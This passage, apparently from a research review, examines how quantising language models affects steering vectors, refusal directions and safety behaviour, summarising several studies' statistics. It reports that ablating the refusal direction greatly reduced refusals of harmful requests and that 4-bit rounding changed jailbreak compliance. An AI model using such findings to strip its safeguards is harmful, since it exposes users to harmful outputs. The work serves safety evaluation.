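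An inconclusive result doesn't show that quantisation had no effect. As *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) points out about 4-bit benchmarks, a small measured difference can mean either that the true effect is small or that the test could not have detected it. A model that solves 54.5% of 200 problems has a standard error of √(0.545 × 0.455 / 200) ≈ 0.035 on a single run, which is above the 0.03 margin. Bhandari and Wade repeated each measurement five times and had planned to combine 12 model-behaviour pairs, but only three were available, so they treat even the INT8 result as descriptive.

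The only interval that excludes zero seems to favour quantisation, since steering lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8 points less in NF4 than in full precision. But NF4 had already cut Mistral's accuracy without steering from 0.545 to 0.365 in one set of runs and from 0.544 to 0.351 in another, while the other models lost 2 to 5 points. With steering, Mistral would still score about 11 points lower in NF4 than in full precision.

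The choice of test also mattered. Bhandari and Wade had first planned to measure accuracy on MMLU, where the model answers with a single token. They steered only the most recent token, so the vector acted once per question, and accuracy stayed the same at every coefficient. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. On GSM8K the model writes out its reasoning, so the vector acts again at each new token and any damage can build up.

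### Steering the length of a reply

Bhandari and Wade also computed vectors from pairs of long-winded and terse answers. Steering towards longer answers lengthened replies gradually at first. Qwen's median reply grew from 203 to 258 tokens at a coefficient of 40, but at higher coefficients some replies ran on until the program cut them off. Steering towards shorter answers reduced length by only 12% to 30% before the models abruptly began to return nothing.

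The usable range of coefficients was −4 to 4 for Mistral and −200 to 200 for Gemma, but each model collapsed at similar coefficients in all three formats. The researchers used only about ten prompts per coefficient, so they could have missed small differences between formats.

The collapse also broke their method of matching effects. An empty reply has a length of zero, and their program counted this as the largest effect. Suppose steering lengthens replies from 200 to 260 tokens before they all fail. Zero is further from 200 than 260 is, so the halfway target becomes 100 tokens, which the model reaches only as it collapses. The measured cost averaged 0.53 where at least 30% of replies failed near the chosen coefficient, and 0.08 where fewer than 5% did. Ignoring coefficients at which more than 10% of replies failed gave more sensible targets.

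### Reusing a vector from the full-precision model

Bhandari and Wade computed a new vector for each format from the model's activations in that format. Their experiments therefore show that a developer can fit and use a steering vector on a quantised model, but not that a vector fitted at full precision would still work after quantisation.

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether a steering vector computed at full precision works as well on a quantised model as one computed on the quantised model. The test used NF4 versions of two base models, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. Makarov steered each NF4 model with each vector and used a classifier to score the toxicity of its continuations of 3,000 prompts. Toxicity did not differ significantly between the two vectors at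 any of the three strengths tested.

Based on the 95% intervals, reusing the vector adds at most 14% to the toxicity that remains after steering with the difference in means. At the highest strength, steering at full precision reduced average toxicity from 0.167 to 0.025 in Gemma and from 0.213 to 0.050 in Granite, so a 14% increase would be less than 0.01. NF4 had a clearer effect on the unsteered models. It made Granite 12% more toxic and Gemma 8% more toxic, though the increase in Gemma was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

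Makarov also tested a method that steers tokens in different ways, since toxic comments include insults, threats and obscenities, which one vector may not cover well. The method sorts the activations from toxic comments into clusters and pairs each cluster with clusters of non-toxic activations. This gives each toxic cluster i its own displacement Dᵢ. The rule is then

h′ = h + α Σ wᵢ(h) Dᵢ

where the weights wᵢ(h) add up to 1 and are larger for clusters near h.

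Makarov proved that the average of the displacements, weighted by cluster size, equals the ordinary difference in means. For example, if two equally large clusters have displacements (2, 1) and (2, −1), a token that gives each cluster a weight of ½ moves by the average displacement, (2, 0), just as in ordinary steering. The method can therefore differ from ordinary steering only if a token's weights differ from the cluster sizes. In the released code for CHaRS, the original version of the method, the weights hardly differed from the cluster sizes, and its results were close to those of a single vector.

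With 32 clusters and weights concentrated on the nearest ones, the method left 39% less toxicity than the single vector in Gemma and 61% less in Granite at the highest strength. In the quantised models, it left 29% to 46% less in Gemma and 56% to 60% less in Granite, and reusing the full-precision version on NF4 again added no significant toxicity. It's unclear whether treating tokens differently caused the improvement, because a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also left about 30% less toxicity than the ordinary one.

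### What a high cosine similarity can prove

Bhandari and Wade compared the directions of their steering vectors as well as the vectors' effects. The INT8 vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.989 to 0.998 with the full-precision vectors (angles of about 4° to 9°), and the NF4 vectors had one of 0.945 to 0.990 (8° to 19°). They conclude that the direction survives quantisation. But each vector is estimated from a sample of examples, so two samples would give slightly different vectors even from the same model.

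Varshney calculated how similar two such estimates should be, a value called the noise floor. Suppose each class has n examples and activations have d coordinates, each varying independently within a class with standard deviation σ. The true class averages are a distance δ apart. A researcher splits the examples in half and computes a difference in means from each half.

An average over n/2 examples has a variance of 2σ²/n in each coordinate, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 4σ²/n. The errors in the two halves are independent and cancel on average in the dot product, but they make both vectors longer:

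expected dot product = δ²

expected squared length = δ² + 4dσ²/n

The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, which gives approximately

E[cos] ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ)

where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ. More examples or better-separated classes raise the floor, and extra coordinates lower it if they add noise without adding separation.

Varshney measured ρ in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. It ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers. At the layer with the highest value, with 89 prompts per class, the formula gives

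κ = 89 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 217.9

E[cos] ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/217.9) ≈ 0.982

With 20 prompts per class, the floor would be about 0.924. A cosine of 0.95 would be above that floor but well below the floor for 89 prompts. The formula compares two halves of one sample. Two separate samples of 89 prompts per class would have half the error variance of those halves and a similarity of about 0.991.

Interpreting Bhandari and Wade's cosines in this way would require n and ρ for their data. A more direct check is to compare the vectors they released. They drew new examples five times for each model, so the similarity between full-precision vectors from different draws would show how much the estimates vary without quantisation.

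Makarov found that quantising to NF4 moved the average steering vector by 11% to 13% of its length. That was two to four times as far as refitting it at full precision on random subsets containing 80% of the comments. An entirely new set of comments should move the vector about 2.8 times as far as such a subset does, so NF4 moved it between 0.7 and 1.5 times as far as a developer should expect from collecting new data.

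### Testing for rotation inside the quantised model

Researchers usually run the same prompts through the original and quantised versions of a model. The sampling errors in the two vectors are then nearly the same, so their cosine can exceed the noise floor even if quantisation has rotated the direction slightly.

A cosine below the floor doesn't prove that the direction has rotated either. Rounding affects some prompts more than others, which can make the quantised model's vector a noisier estimate of a direction that hasn't moved. To check for this, Varshney split the quantised model's examples in half 200 times and measured the average cosine between the two halves' vectors. Varshney counted the direction as rotated if its cosine with the full-precision direction was more than two standard deviations below that average.

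| Format | Cosine with full-precision direction | Average agreement at full precision | Average agreement in the quantised model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.9999 | 0.9825 | 0.9827 | No detectable movement |
| INT4 | 0.9647 | 0.9825 | 0.9803 | Rotated |

For INT4 the standard deviation was 0.0052, so the cutoff is 0.9803 − 2 × 0.0052 = 0.9699. The measured value, 0.9647, is below the cutoff, and the estimates inside the INT4 model were only slightly noisier than at full precision, so noise doesn't explain the drop.

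For INT8, the test could only have detected a cosine below about 0.972, so Varshney sensibly doesn't claim that the direction was preserved. But a cosine of 0.9999 is an angle of less than 1°, so a developer who computed the vector from these prompts would get almost the same one in either format.

The INT4 rotation is also modest, at about 15°. A full-precision vector would still have 96% of its length along the new direction, so it could well keep most of its effect. A steering experiment could test this. Varshney ran one with 45,000 replies but withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the automatic refusal detector against human judgement. Varshney does report that removing the refusal direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests in every format.

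### The refusal direction in compressed models

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) computed refusal directions for two Llama chat models before and after compression. With 8-bit LLM.int8() and AWQ, the cosine similarity between the original and compressed models' directions was 0.996 for Llama-2-7B and 0.99 to 0.994 for Llama-3-8B. With pruning, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

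Varshney argues that nobody can interpret the 0.996 because Chhabra and Khalili don't report n. However, they do state that they used 128 training prompts per class. If ρ is the same in Llama-2-7B as in Varshney's model, the noise floor is

1 / (1 + 4 × 4,096 / (128 × 61.33²)) ≈ 0.967

If each of Llama's 4,096 coordinates instead separates the classes as well as each of Qwen's 1,536 did, ρ is larger and the floor is about 0.987. The reported 0.996 is above both floors. This is only a rough check because the values of ρ come from a different model, and Chhabra and Khalili seem to have used the same prompts before and after compression. Still, a cosine of 0.996 corresponds to an angle of about 5°, so 8-bit quantisation changed the estimated direction very little.

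The low cosines for pruned models probably exaggerate how much pruning rotated the direction. Chhabra and Khalili chose the layer and token where the direction worked best in each model. In four of the five pruned models, that choice differed from the one in the original model, so the cosines compare directions from different layers or tokens. In the fifth, the layer and token were the same, and the cosine was 0.902.

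The original direction also remained useful after pruning. When the researchers strengthened the pruned models' weights along it, successful attacks fell by up to 41% (from 17 in 100 prompts to about 10).

Chhabra and Khalili suggest that quantised models are safer than pruned ones because their refusal direction survives, but they tested quantisation only at 8 bits. At 4 bits, seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions that Kadadekar tested refused noticeably fewer harmful requests than the original models.

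### A shifted score or a weaker signal

Quantisation can change where activations lie along a direction even if the direction itself stays the same. This matters for a probe that uses the direction with a fixed threshold.

If quantisation adds the same amount to every score, moving the threshold by that amount restores the original accuracy. If quantisation instead weakens the signal, accuracy is harder to restore. Suppose that harmless prompts have an average score of −1 and harmful ones an average of 1, and that each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 0 classifies 84% of prompts correctly.

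If the averages shrink to −0.3 and 0.3 while the standard deviation stays at 1, the classes overlap much more. AUROC falls to 0.66, and accuracy at a threshold of 0 falls to 62%. Moving the threshold can't raise accuracy, because 0 is already the best choice.

Varshney produced both kinds of fault in artificial data with 1,200 examples and 64 coordinates. The last column gives the slope of a line fitted to the new scores against the old ones.

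| Change | AUROC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, new threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Large shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Signal reduced to 60% | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.69 |
| Signal reduced to 30% | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.45 |

The large shift brought accuracy close to chance without changing AUROC. A new threshold restored almost all of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap also appears in the first row, where nothing had changed. The new threshold recovered much less of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened. Repairing that loss calls for a new probe that can use other coordinates. The slope stayed at 1 after the shift and fell as the signal weakened.

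These faults were artificial, so the table doesn't show how often quantisation causes them. The average size of the activations' component along the refusal direction was 93% of its full-precision value in the INT4 version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and almost unchanged in the INT8 version.

### Does the particular rounding error matter?

After quantisation, refusal rates can fall in one model and rise in another. This may be because models respond differently to any disturbance of a given size, or because the exact pattern of rounding errors matters. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated these explanations by giving models artificial errors of the same size as the rounding errors.

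Kaya first found two changes in behaviour large enough to study. In one test, the model was given a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. After 4-bit quantisation, the share of harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, according to an automated judge. In the other test, models replied freely to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. Compliance by Llama-3.2-3B fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. But it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

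If W is a model's original weights and E is the rounding error, the quantised model has weights W + E. Kaya also built a version with weights W − E, which reverses every error, and six versions with random errors of the same size, three made by shuffling the real errors and three by using random noise. The table gives the change in compliance in percentage points, using the first test for Qwen and the second for Llama. Q4_K_M is a 4-bit GGUF format.

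| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Rounding errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Reversing the rounding errors reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed result was significant on its own. Random errors had little effect on average, so the particular pattern of rounding errors mattered. But individual sets of random errors changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, so a study that used only one set could have reached the wrong conclusion.

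Kaya also scaled the errors E by a factor a, using weights W + aE. Compliance changed almost in proportion to a, much as behaviour can change with the coefficient in weak steering. At half the normal error, Llama was 5.8 points less compliant, but its predictions on harmless text had barely changed, so a developer who checked only perplexity would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

Comparing individual replies can be just as misleading. With 8-bit quantisation, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts in the first test, but roughly the same number changed in each direction and the overall rates did not differ significantly. Kaya therefore recommends comparing rates on the same prompts and using an 8-bit version as a reference for how much replies change when overall behaviour does not.

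The refusal direction didn't reliably predict these changes. The 4-bit rounding moved Qwen's activations away from refusal, as expected, but activations in some other versions moved nearly as far without the model becoming more compliant. The 4-bit model's activations moved even further on the jailbreak prompts, where its compliance had not increased. For Llama, the correlation between the shift in activations and the change in compliance across 14 versions was only −0.54.

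### Beyond rounded weights

Most of this evidence concerns methods that mainly round weights, on models of at most 9 billion parameters. Varshney only simulated quantisation, and Bhandari and Wade left out formats that store both weights and activations in few bits.

Rounding activations to 4 bits does more damage, but some steering still works. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* reports an experiment that steered attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. Steering the 30 heads that attended most to the answer in a retrieval task raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B with 4-bit activations from 0.420 to 0.541. The same steering helped the full-precision model about as much, raising its accuracy to 0.609, so the gap between the two models remained. Subtracting the average rounding error from the activations did not help.

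Developers can also quantise the key-value cache, which stores information about earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that 3-bit rounding of this cache caused an error of 7.50 along the refusal direction in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B, in large part because Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large. The paper links the error along the refusal direction to the loss of safe behaviour, but Kaya's results are a reason to measure refusals directly.

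With still fewer bits, steering may not work at all. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) compares the structure of activations in quantised and full-precision models, layer by layer. The 4-bit model kept most of the original structure, but almost none of it was recognisable in the 2-bit model. A vector from the full-precision model is unlikely to work in the 2-bit model, and changing the threshold or increasing the coefficient would not restore the missing structure.
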